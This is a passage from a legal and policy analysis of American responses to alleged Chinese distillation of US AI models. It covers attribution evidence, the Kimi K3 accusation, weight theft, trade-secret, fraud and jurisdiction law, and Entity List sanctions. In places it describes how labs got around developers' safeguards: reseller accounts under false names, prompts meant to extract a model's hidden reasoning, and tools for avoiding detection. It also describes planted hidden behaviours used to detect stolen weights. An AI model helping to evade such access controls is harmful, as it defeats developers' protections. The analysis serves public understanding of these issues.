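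Linking those accounts to a lab requires other evidence. Anthropic says it attributed its February cases with high confidence, using internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. Evidence that points to a specific researcher could help a prosecutor choose a defendant, while timing is mainly useful for supporting other evidence.

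Resellers make attribution less certain. When Anthropic closed one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool, where some accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An official in the reseller example therefore could not assume that all of an account's requests came from one lab. The official would also need the US cloud company's records, because Amazon's cloud business promises customers not to share their inputs or outputs with the model's developer.

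In most cases, account and traffic data can show that a lab collected answers, but not what it did with them. To prove that the lab trained a model on them, investigators would normally need a witness, internal documents or traces in the finished model. Some labs gave Anthropic further evidence by using Claude for the training work itself. According to Anthropic, SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs. Logs of that work would be much stronger evidence that a lab used the answers than a count of exchanges.

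Anthropic competes with the labs it accuses and has lobbied for restrictions on them, so a court would want to see the logs. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin that American companies had chosen lobbying over civil lawsuits because neither Chinese nor US law clearly defines distillation. As a result, the accused labs have not had the chance to cross-examine Anthropic's investigators.

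### The September advisory

In their advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Anthropic has also named five of the six. The agencies' agreement adds some weight because they can combine information from several developers with intelligence that no company has. It is not fully independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

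A defence lawyer could challenge some of the published details. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, and R1 had come out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3, but the dates as printed are inconsistent. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence allowing almost any use.

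These problems do not refute the main accusation, and the agencies may have unpublished evidence that supports it. But an official preparing a sanctions file should check the underlying records rather than just copy the advisory.

### The Kimi K3 accusation

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, in mid-July 2026. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk). The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot specifically, writing in a post, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. According to Chow (*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*,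 2026), Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had used its outputs to build K3.

Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied sarcastically that, since Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also reports that several researchers called the accusation "political" or "reckless".

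Xian's argument is weaker than it sounds. A lab could build most of a model first and train it on Fable's answers only in the final stage, which can take far less time than the earlier stages. Moonshot may also have had longer than 15 days. eWeek reports that Fable 5 came under restrictions on 12 June, which suggests that some people were already using it by then.

The American case also has a gap. The September advisory repeats the claim that Moonshot took "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's report, published two days later, says most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Claude Opus. The only lab the report describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic may have told the government more than it published. There is good public evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's answers, but much less that it used Fable's answers to build K3.

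Watermarks could help as evidence if the government showed them. In the strict sense, a watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer hides in its model's answers, and a model trained on those answers may reproduce it. People also use the word loosely for telltale habits, such as a Chinese model calling itself Claude. Either could suggest that an American model's outputs entered the training data, but not how they got there. The lab might have bought transcripts from a reseller, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, or gathered AI-written text from the public web. A model without such traces may still have been trained on American models' outputs. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes work at the University of Science and Technology of China on tools for avoiding detection.

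China's Ministry of Commerce gave Beijing's first direct reply to the K3 accusation. It flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by CSET, Toner's research centre. After the September advisory, the ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The legal objection has some force, since the legal status of distillation is unsettled. The factual denial is harder to accept without an explanation of the accounts and traffic that Anthropic describes.

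When Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Alibaba had not responded to Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who saw the charge as an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. Less than three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

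The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the named companies' model development. CNAS supports a similar view. It cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Even divided among three labs, this would far exceed the roughly 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for R1's supervised fine-tuning.

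But the labs took unequal shares. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges, which would contain only 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens at the same average length. CNAS's argument is much stronger for MiniMax, which accounted for 13 million exchanges.

CNAS also quotes a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts", and notes that China has a less developed industry for supplying expert training data. Anthropic reports that, in its own experiments, distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the labs collected. The labs therefore probably benefited, but the gain for a lab with other good sources of data may differ from the gain in an experiment.

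Fedasiuk credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and receiving rewards for good results. He also regards Moonshot's work on groups of cooperating AI agents as the company's own. Toner considers several other factors at least as important as distillation.

Test scores cannot settle whether distillation drives Chinese progress. SCSP uses an index that combines more than 50 tests and puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. The gap grew during what the agencies describe as the first year of the campaigns. This counts against the view that distillation drives Chinese progress, but the Chinese labs might have fallen further behind without it.

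K3's results are similarly ambiguous. It scored 158 on the same index, against 163 for Fable 5, but British and American government testers found its cyber abilities significantly below those of other leading models, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports. Moonshot might have distilled Fable's other skills while Anthropic's safeguards protected the cyber ones, or it might have had other priorities.

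A better test of how much distillation helps may be under way. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic claimed in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. If that continues and Chinese models keep improving at the same pace, the claim that distillation is the core of their development will look weak. For now, the evidence supports a real benefit, but its size is unknown. Officials usually don't need to show how much a lab gained, because the Entity List standard, for example, depends on what the lab did.

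### Evidence of a government role

The agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker claim than saying it ordered them. CNAS thinks the labs' similar methods may be a sign of coordination, but the labs could also have learned those methods from the resellers they shared.

There is stronger evidence that military institutions distil American models for themselves. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patent applications, which found several military-linked institutions using the models' outputs. That finding could support restrictions on those institutions, but it does not show that anyone in government directed Moonshot or Alibaba.

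Some of Anthropic's findings are evidence against close state control. Among the requests that Moonshot forwarded, Anthropic found surveillance footage from cameras outside Chinese military facilities. A user had given the footage to Kimi, and Anthropic thinks that user was probably linked to the military. DeepSeek forwarded work on a Chinese police system. A government supervising these operations would hardly have wanted an American company to receive such material.

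### How a thin record fails in court

Two Chinese companies showed in 2021 that courts can suspend national-security restrictions when the government's evidence is weak. A 1998 law required the Defense Department to list "Communist Chinese military companies", and in November 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to bar Americans from investing in them. By mid-January 2021 the list contained 44 companies. Three of them sued, and two won preliminary injunctions, which suspended the restrictions while the cases continued (Hawes and Li 2023, *Alternate Realities*).

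The phone maker Xiaomi won the first injunction, on 12 March 2021. The Defense Department had relied mainly on two facts: Xiaomi was investing in 5G and AI, and its founder had received a government award for entrepreneurs. Judge Rudolph Contreras found that neither came close to showing an affiliation with the Chinese military. Ordinary electronics companies were investing in the same technologies, and hundreds of other businesspeople had received the award. On 5 May he granted a similar injunction to Luokung, a Nasdaq-listed mapping company.

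The government argued that national security required the restrictions. Contreras was unconvinced, partly because the department had left its power to list companies unused for about twenty years. The government removed Xiaomi from the list that May, and Luokung was not on the new list that President Biden issued in June.

Courts have sometimes been less sceptical. In 2025 another judge in Washington upheld the Defense Department's listings of the sensor maker Hesai and the drone maker DJI, under a newer and broader law and with fuller records. The department won when it could connect its evidence to the definition Congress had written.

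Xiaomi is also one of the labs in Anthropic's September report. If a sanctions order covered companies that use fraudulent accounts to obtain a model's outputs, the logs of some 400,000 requests from more than 1,500 accounts would bear directly on whether Xiaomi had done so. If officials instead used those logs to call Xiaomi a military company, they would risk repeating the mistake of 2021. They would face a similar problem if their case against Moonshot rested on K3's high scores and its release soon after Fable. A bill in Congress that calls for an official assessment and a public list of offenders could at least give the government a reason to gather better evidence.

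### Proving the theft of weights

Collecting a model's answers for distillation is fairly easy to document, but the benefit to the collector is hard to measure. When someone copies the weights, the benefit hardly needs proving, since whoever has the file has the model. Secret weights also fit the legal definition of a trade secret much better than answers a developer sells to customers.

Investigators who can obtain the suspect file can compare its weights with the original's. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so separately trained models end up with different weights, and a close match across billions of weights practically rules out coincidence. Further training changes the weights but usually leaves a recognisable resemblance.

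If the foreign company keeps the model's weights on its own servers, investigators may see only the model's answers. They can then look for unusual responses to rare inputs, or for a hidden behavior that the developer planted. A direct copy of the weights would retain that behavior in full. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* found that such behavior passed only weakly through a model's outputs, so this test could help distinguish weight theft from distillation.

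An intruder who steals a model is often harder to identify than someone who distills it, because the intruder does not need a customer account or a payment card. An insider may be easier to trace. According to the indictment of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, he pasted confidential material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. These steps left records that Google could find.

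A developer may also fail to notice a theft, and large thefts do happen. Toner describes an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023, and hackers who took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data, in 2026. The weights of a leading model are about that size.

Even a perfect match between the two files would show only that the company abroad had the stolen model. If the company had bought the file from an intermediary, prosecutors would still have to prove that it knew the file was stolen.

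## Whether US courts can reach a foreign developer

A US developer with good evidence against a Chinese AI lab can sue the lab, and the Justice Department can prosecute it. Either case can fail because the statute doesn't cover what the lab did abroad, the court has no power over the lab, or a judgment or arrest warrant can't be enforced. A lab that distils an American model deals with an American company every day, but it is hard to say which law it has broken. Copying the weights breaks several laws, but a court may have no power over the company that ends up with them if that company has never dealt with anyone in the United States.

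### When a US statute covers conduct abroad

American judges presume that a federal statute applies only to conduct in the United States unless Congress clearly authorises applying it elsewhere, which is called extraterritorial application. They do this partly to avoid clashes with other countries' laws.

In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court revived the presumption that US statutes do not apply abroad. Australian investors had sued an Australian bank in New York over shares they bought in Australia, and argued that the fraud began at the bank's Florida subsidiary. The Court rejected the claim because Congress had given no sign that the securities statute covered foreign share purchases.

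*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) set out a two-step test. A judge first asks whether Congress clearly made a statute apply abroad. If so, it applies as far as Congress provided. If not, the judge identifies the conduct the statute is mainly concerned with, and the claim can proceed only if that conduct took place in the United States.

In *Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023), an American maker of remote controls had won about $96 million from European companies that used its trademarks, almost entirely for sales outside the United States. The Supreme Court set the award aside because the lower courts had not considered where the companies used the marks. In distillation cases, the injured developer is American but the training happens in China, so unless Congress has made a statute apply abroad, the American developer must point to something the Chinese lab or its reseller did in the United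 States.

### Trade secrets and the Motorola case

Congress gave trade-secret law unusually broad reach outside the United States. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) let owners sue. Both laws are in the same chapter of the federal criminal code, and Section 1837 extends that chapter to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or a US organisation, or if "an act in furtherance of the offense was committed in the United States".

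The leading case on how much of the conduct must happen in the United States is the Seventh Circuit's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024). Hytera, a Shenzhen radio maker struggling to develop a digital radio, hired three of Motorola's engineers in Malaysia, who brought more than 10,000 technical documents with them. Hytera copied Motorola's source code into its own radios so directly that minor coding errors appeared in the same places.

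The engineers took the files in Malaysia, but Hytera later showed the radios at American trade shows. The court held that marketing a product built on a stolen secret counts as using the secret. Hytera had therefore committed an act in the United States, and Motorola could recover Hytera's profits on sales anywhere in the world. The court added that the American act need not be illegal in itself or have caused the foreign sales, as long as it shows that the operation was under way. The court upheld $135.8 million in compensation and $271.6 million in punitive damages.

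A trial judge in Chicago has since applied this broadly. Epstein Becker Green's *Extraterritorial Application of the DTSA* describes a claim against a Canadian who allegedly downloaded a company's documents in Canada. The judge let the claim proceed because the defendant had earlier visited Chicago and discussed the documents with a co-defendant.

Several scholars criticized the Motorola ruling in *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit’s Motorola Decision* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2024), objecting that the trade shows had not been shown to be connected to the foreign sales. They also cited the Supreme Court's warning in *RJR Nabisco* that private suits over foreign conduct can cause international friction because no prosecutor decides whether to bring them. In *Hyter-ritoriality*, Clifner (2026) argues that the court wrongly equated "offense" with "misappropriation". On his reading,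 the offense is the improper acquisition of the secret, so later marketing would not be enough.

Hytera (2025) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the right to sue applies abroad at all. The trade-secret award still stood in July 2026. The Seventh Circuit's rulings don't bind courts in California, where several leading AI developers are based, but a federal trial judge there approved the same reasoning in 2022.

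The copied-weights example would probably satisfy even the critics. If the employee or intruder copied the file from a server in the United States, the acquisition happened there, and everything the foreign company does with the model follows from it. The company would have a better defence if it bought the file later from a broker, since it could argue its purchase was a separate operation.

The developer might also claim the development costs the company avoided, even if the company had not yet made a profit. These costs came to $73.6 million in Motorola's case and could be hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading AI model.

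### Whether answers sold to customers can be secrets

Information is a trade secret under the federal statute if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. A closed model's weights fit this definition well, but its answers to customers' prompts do not, because the developer sells them, usually without asking customers to keep them confidential.

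A developer could argue instead that the secret is what millions of answers reveal together. The best precedent is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a competitor used a program to collect more than 43 million life-insurance quotes from a free public website. A federal appeals court held that the database behind the quotes could be a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote, and that collecting so many by machine could be improper.

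That argument is weaker for an AI model. The quotes came from Compulife's database, so the competitor had copied part of it. A distilling lab gets new text that the model wrote on request and never obtains the weights. The lab could also call its work reverse engineering, which the DTSA expressly permits. The developer would reply that the statute treats misrepresentation as improper, and that the lab got access only by having a reseller lie about who was asking.

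A claim limited to the model's hidden reasoning might have a better chance. Some developers try to keep that reasoning secret by showing customers only a summary of the steps a model takes before it answers. If a lab prompted such a model to write out its reasoning in full, the prompts would look more like an attempt to get around a protective measure. But the developer would have to show that the model's response actually revealed the hidden reasoning.

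These arguments are untested, and LawAI's view that a trade-secret claim would very probably fail still seems right for ordinary answers. IAPS wants Congress to amend Huizenga's bill so that the labs the bill identifies count as having engaged in activity connected to significant trade-secret theft. The amendment would help the government impose sanctions, but a developer suing under the DTSA would still have to prove that it had a trade secret.

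Companies nonetheless rely on trade-secret law because AI has few other intellectual-property protections, according to lawyers in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Such suits are hard to win even between American companies. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a judge dismissed the suit by Elon Musk's xAI because it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

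### Computer fraud and wire fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or going beyond the access allowed. It can usually be applied to conduct abroad, because it covers computers used in US commerce or communications, including some located outside the US. It clearly covers an intruder who breaks into a developer's network from another country and copies the weights.

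An employee who copies model weights may not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for an improper purpose. If the developer's employee was allowed to open the weights file, prosecutors would have to rely on trade-secret law.

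The reseller also has valid passwords, although it obtained them under false names. According to Just Security, these fraudulent credentials may make the CFAA a more direct fit for distillation than trade-secret law. Maldonado writes in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* that neither statute is likely to be enough against industrial-scale extraction.

A developer's chances improve once it has told the reseller to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the appeals court that covers California held that a company violated the CFAA when it kept using Facebook's computers after receiving a cease-and-desist letter and got around a technical block to do so. The court also said that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. A developer should therefore ban the reseller by name, if it can identify it, and keep records of every new account.

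Even then, the developer that sues might win little money. The CFAA lets victims recover certain losses, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion, but it is poorly suited to recovering the profits a lab makes from its finished model.

Prosecutors may find wire fraud easier to prove against the reseller. Wire fraud means using false statements and electronic communications to obtain money or property. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to induce someone to make a deal can be enough, even if the liar does not intend to cause a financial loss. A reseller that paid every bill could therefore still be guilty. It would probably argue that a model's answers are a service and not property, an issue the Court did not need to consider in that case. Courts of appeals have generally treated wire fraud as domestic when communications through the United States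 were central to the scheme, as the reseller's prompts would be.

### Breach of the terms of service

Contract claims avoid the presumption against extraterritoriality because they rest mainly on the parties' agreement and state law, not on an act of Congress. The breach in the reseller example is also easy to describe, since the reseller broke its promise not to use the answers to train a competing model or pass them to someone who would.

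But the lab made no promise to the developer. To hold the lab liable, the developer would have to show that the reseller acted as the lab's agent, or sue the lab for inducing the breach. It would also have to prove a loss, even though the reseller paid for every answer. The developer could argue that it lost customers to the new model, but the lab would attribute the model's success to its own engineers, other data and lower prices.

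Copyright law can also block claims based on a company's terms of use. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the social network X's claims against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts. He thought X was using its terms to create a private copyright system over material it did not own. A developer sued for copying a model could make a similar argument about the model's answers, though a closed model's answers, unlike X's posts, are not public.

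Breach of contract is also a weak basis for public penalties. Maldonado argues that terms of service differ between companies, change often, and forbid many things that pose little security risk. She proposes that Congress define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction.

In the copied-weights example, the employee almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement, so the developer has a good contract claim against the employee, but the foreign company signed no agreement.

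### Copyright

Copyright is of little use against distillation. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to qualify for US copyright, and most answers from an AI model have none. OpenAI and Anthropic also give customers whatever rights the companies have in the outputs, so the developer would seldom own anything to sue over.

Copyright claims over copied weights are harder to assess because no court has settled whether weights have a human author. People write the training code and choose the data, but an algorithm sets the numbers. The program code that usually accompanies the weights has better protection.

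Unlike trade-secret law, the Copyright Act does not apply abroad. A copyright owner can recover profits made abroad only if someone first infringed the copyright in the United States and that infringement led to the foreign copies. Motorola failed this test because it kept its code on a main server in Illinois and on copies of that server elsewhere, and could not prove which one the engineers in Malaysia had used. The Seventh Circuit therefore limited the copyright damages to Hytera's American sales and expected the original $136.3 million to shrink by perhaps a factor of ten. An AI developer that keeps its weights in data centres in several countries should keep logs that show which copy someone took.

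### The dispute over the word "theft"

Rozen and Vicens (2026) report in *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* that US officials have described distillation as the copying of American labs' intellectual property. AFP (2026) uses the blunter word "theft" in its headline, *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals*.

Critics answer that the American labs did much the same. They trained their models on text from the internet, sometimes apparently against websites' terms, and many authors and publishers have sued them. Just Security reports that after Anthropic's February accusations, Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models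 on Chinese Examples* (2026) reported a similar charge from Beijing in July, shortly after the accusation against Moonshot.

Just Security replies that the Chinese campaigns used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and deliberately evaded access controls, while people whose work American labs used can sue those labs in American courts. It also argues that the government has a national-security interest in keeping the models' abilities from the Chinese military, however the American labs behaved.

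The security argument gives the government a reason to act, but it doesn't show that distillation is theft. The fraud argument is better, though it applies to how the labs got access and has little bearing on training on the answers. The critics have a good case about the training itself. American developers defend their own training as fair use, an exception in copyright law, on the grounds that a model learns from a text instead of republishing it. A Chinese lab can make the same argument about Claude's answers. The developers could respond that a rival model competes directly with the one it learned from, whereas a chatbot rarely replaces a novel, though many novelists would dispute that.

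The labs' past conduct would rarely be a complete defence. A judge can refuse an injunction to a company that has behaved badly, but normally only if the misconduct relates directly to its claim. Pirating books is not closely related to a claim about a reseller's false accounts.

"Theft" accurately describes copying secret weights, but "fraud" and "breach of contract" better describe the likely wrongs in distillation. Those terms also name the claims that a prosecutor or a developer's lawyer would need to prove.

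### Power over the defendant

Even if a statute covers conduct abroad, a court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. A US court can hear almost any claim against a company that is incorporated or headquartered where the court sits. It can hear a claim against another company only if the claim arises from or relates to something the company deliberately did in, or aimed at, that place. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that harm to an American is not enough. For claims under federal law, a court can count a foreign company's dealings with the whole country if no state's courts could hear the case.

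The reseller would probably meet this test. It opened accounts with an American company, paid that company and sent it millions of prompts. If the terms of service named a California court, the reseller probably also agreed to be sued there. The lab's connection is less direct, but a court could attribute the reseller's dealings to the lab if the reseller was acting on the lab's instructions. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and similar evidence would help connect the lab to those dealings.

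In the copied-weights example, a company that recruited the employee or hired the intruder aimed its conduct at the United States, but a company that bought the file from a broker in another country might not have done so, especially if it knew little about the file's origin and sold nothing to Americans. The developer whose weights were copied could then have a strong trade-secret claim but be unable to bring it in a US court.

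Congress may be able to widen the courts' power. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that treated certain conduct as consent to be sued in American courts over terrorism. It held that the Constitution limits the jurisdiction of federal courts less strictly than that of state courts. The Court did not say how far Congress could go, and a law about AI models would not have the same history behind it.

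Criminal cases depend more on the defendant's physical presence. Federal courts do not begin a trial without the defendant, so an engineer who stays in China can be charged but not tried.

### Linwei Ding, a defendant within reach

When the defendant is in the United States, prosecutors can do much more. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google between May 2022 and April 2023, while negotiating to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He later founded his own AI company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his personal computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

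Agents arrested him in March 2024. Because his employer had the network records and he was before a US court, prosecutors did not have to ask China for help. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

On 20 August, however, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned part of the verdict, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. He found too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government and cited Chinese national policy to investors. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins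 Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports, but upheld the convictions for stealing trade secrets. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors in a weight-theft case should therefore charge ordinary trade-secret theft even if they suspect a government was involved. If they could not prove a government link with Ding in custody and his files in evidence, they would find it harder to prove one against someone in Beijing. The Chinese side of the business also remained largely untouched until October, when the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four related entities.

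### No distillation case so far

As of early December 2026, no US developer appears to have sued a Chinese lab over distillation, and the Justice Department has not announced any indictments for it.

The weak legal theories are probably one reason developers are reluctant to sue. A developer that sued would also have to answer the defendant's demands for evidence, possibly including records of its own training data. An early defeat might be worse than no case, because a ruling that distillation broke no law would weaken the US government's position with Beijing and other countries.

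Prosecutors are more willing to act when the law is clear. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges in March against three people for allegedly diverting AI servers to China in violation of export-control laws. The case does not require deciding whether a model's answers are property.

### Service, extradition and collection in China

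To sue a foreign developer, a plaintiff has to serve it with the court papers. China has joined the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on sending legal documents abroad, but objects to service by post. Plaintiffs have to go through its Ministry of Justice, which can take more than a year. The ministry can also refuse a request it thinks threatens China's sovereignty or security. American judges disagree about whether email is a lawful alternative. The plaintiff can avoid the problem if the foreign developer has a US subsidiary or representative that can accept the papers for it.

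Evidence stored in China is also hard to obtain. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without official approval. A lab could cite that law to refuse an American judge's order to produce its training records. The judge could penalise the lab for refusing, but would still not have the records.

The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and Chinese law forbids handing over Chinese citizens. An accused engineer therefore mainly risks arrest while traveling abroad. Belgium extradited Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, to the United States in 2018, and an Ohio jury convicted him of economic espionage. The United States returned him in a prisoner exchange in 2024. The reseller's owner would be more exposed in Singapore, which has an extradition treaty with the United States, than in Hong Kong, because the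 United States suspended its extradition agreement with Hong Kong in 2020. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so a request based on fraud or hacking would be more likely to succeed than one based on distillation.

Criminal charges may bring only some of a foreign company's employees to court. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged seven Hytera employees in 2021. One, Gee Siong Kok, pleaded guilty and agreed to cooperate. The other six are still wanted.

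An American civil judgment is not automatically enforceable in China. Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments since 2017, but guidance from China's highest court excludes intellectual-property and unfair-competition cases from the rules that make enforcement easier. The guidance also lets judges refuse damages that clearly exceed the actual loss, which could affect awards like Motorola's in its trade-secret case, two-thirds of which was punitive.

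Motorola Solutions (2026) reports that by 4 July 2026, more than nine years after suing, it had nevertheless received $232 million towards the original $543.7 million award, partly through the bankruptcy of Hytera's American subsidiaries. It had separately received $61 million in royalties in 2024.

Hytera resisted for much of that time. The Seventh Circuit describes deleted documents, fabricated evidence of research costs, and a long-secret case in Shenzhen that Hytera pursued in defiance of an American order. Law360's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. et al v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd. et al* records that a judge held Hytera in contempt in August 2025, after it sold a subsidiary for €75.5 million while under orders not to transfer assets. Hytera still owed $489 million. In March 2026 another judge required Hytera to pay Motorola $100 million a year as a condition of its probation for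 trade-secret conspiracy.

American courts had leverage over Hytera because it had sold radios in the United States and owned companies abroad. They would have less leverage over a Chinese AI lab that earns most of its money at home and gives its model away elsewhere.

### What an uncollectable judgment is good for

A developer that cannot collect a judgment in China can ask American courts to seize money that customers, cloud companies or investors owe the lab, and can ask courts in other countries to recognise the judgment. The lab would still owe the debt if it later opened an office in London or tried to sell its shares in New York, and the developer could try to collect there.

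An injunction may be more useful than damages. Under federal procedure, it binds the defendant and anyone who receives notice of it and actively helps the defendant break it. In the copied-weights example, a judge could forbid the foreign company to use or distribute the model. An American cloud company that knowingly kept running the model for the foreign company would then risk contempt. The foreign company could still run the model on its own servers in China, so the order would do more to protect the American market than the secret itself.

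Filing a lawsuit also lets a developer demand records from American companies before it knows whom it is suing. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, accusing them of using stolen customer credentials to sell access to its AI services. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Two months later the company named four alleged members of the group, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A developer could use the same method against the reseller's accounts, payment processors and web addresses, even if it never collected damages.

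Court findings can also support other government measures, but their value depends on how the court reached them. If the foreign lab contests the case and loses, an agency can cite evidence that survived cross-examination. If the lab never appears, the judge generally accepts the plaintiff's factual claims as true, so a default judgment will persuade few people who doubted them.

An indictment establishes even less, since a grand jury hears only the prosecution's side. It can still disrupt a career, because the person charged risks arrest when traveling abroad. The Chinese military officers whom US prosecutors charged with hacking in 2014 have never stood trial, but an AI researcher is more likely than an army officer to want to attend a conference in Vancouver or take a job in Singapore.

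## Putting a foreign developer on the Entity List

The Commerce Department can put a foreign AI lab on the Entity List without going to court. Once its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a notice, suppliers need a licence to provide the lab with anything the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover. How much this hurts the lab depends on what it buys and whether it can get the same thing elsewhere.

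### How a company gets on and off the list

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury departments are also members. Any of them can propose a company. The committee normally votes within 30 days, and a majority is enough to add the company. A department that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president. An AI developer can send the committee evidence about a lab that distils its model, but can't force a vote.

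The regulations give examples of conduct that justifies a listing, such as helping terrorists or obstructing American checks on how a buyer uses exported goods. Distillation is not among them, but the examples are not exhaustive.

A lab might still object that Congress did not intend the list for this purpose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce list foreign parties that threaten national security and foreign policy, but ties this power to a passage about weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Copying a competitor's chatbot does not obviously fall into any of these categories.

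A Chinese textile company that Commerce had listed over forced labour made a similar argument in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), but a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing. Congress has exempted these decisions from ordinary court review, so the company had to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded the statute. Other parts of the statute arguably supported the listing. A lab listed only for distillation would probably lose too, but Commerce would have a stronger case if it also cited military use of the lab's models.

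In November 2026 BIS listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the terms. Suppliers need a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", and BIS will normally refuse applications under a "presumption of denial". BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. It did not have to claim that any diversion had happened. The 2018 act also lets BIS list a company without advance notice, which gives the company less time to stockpile.

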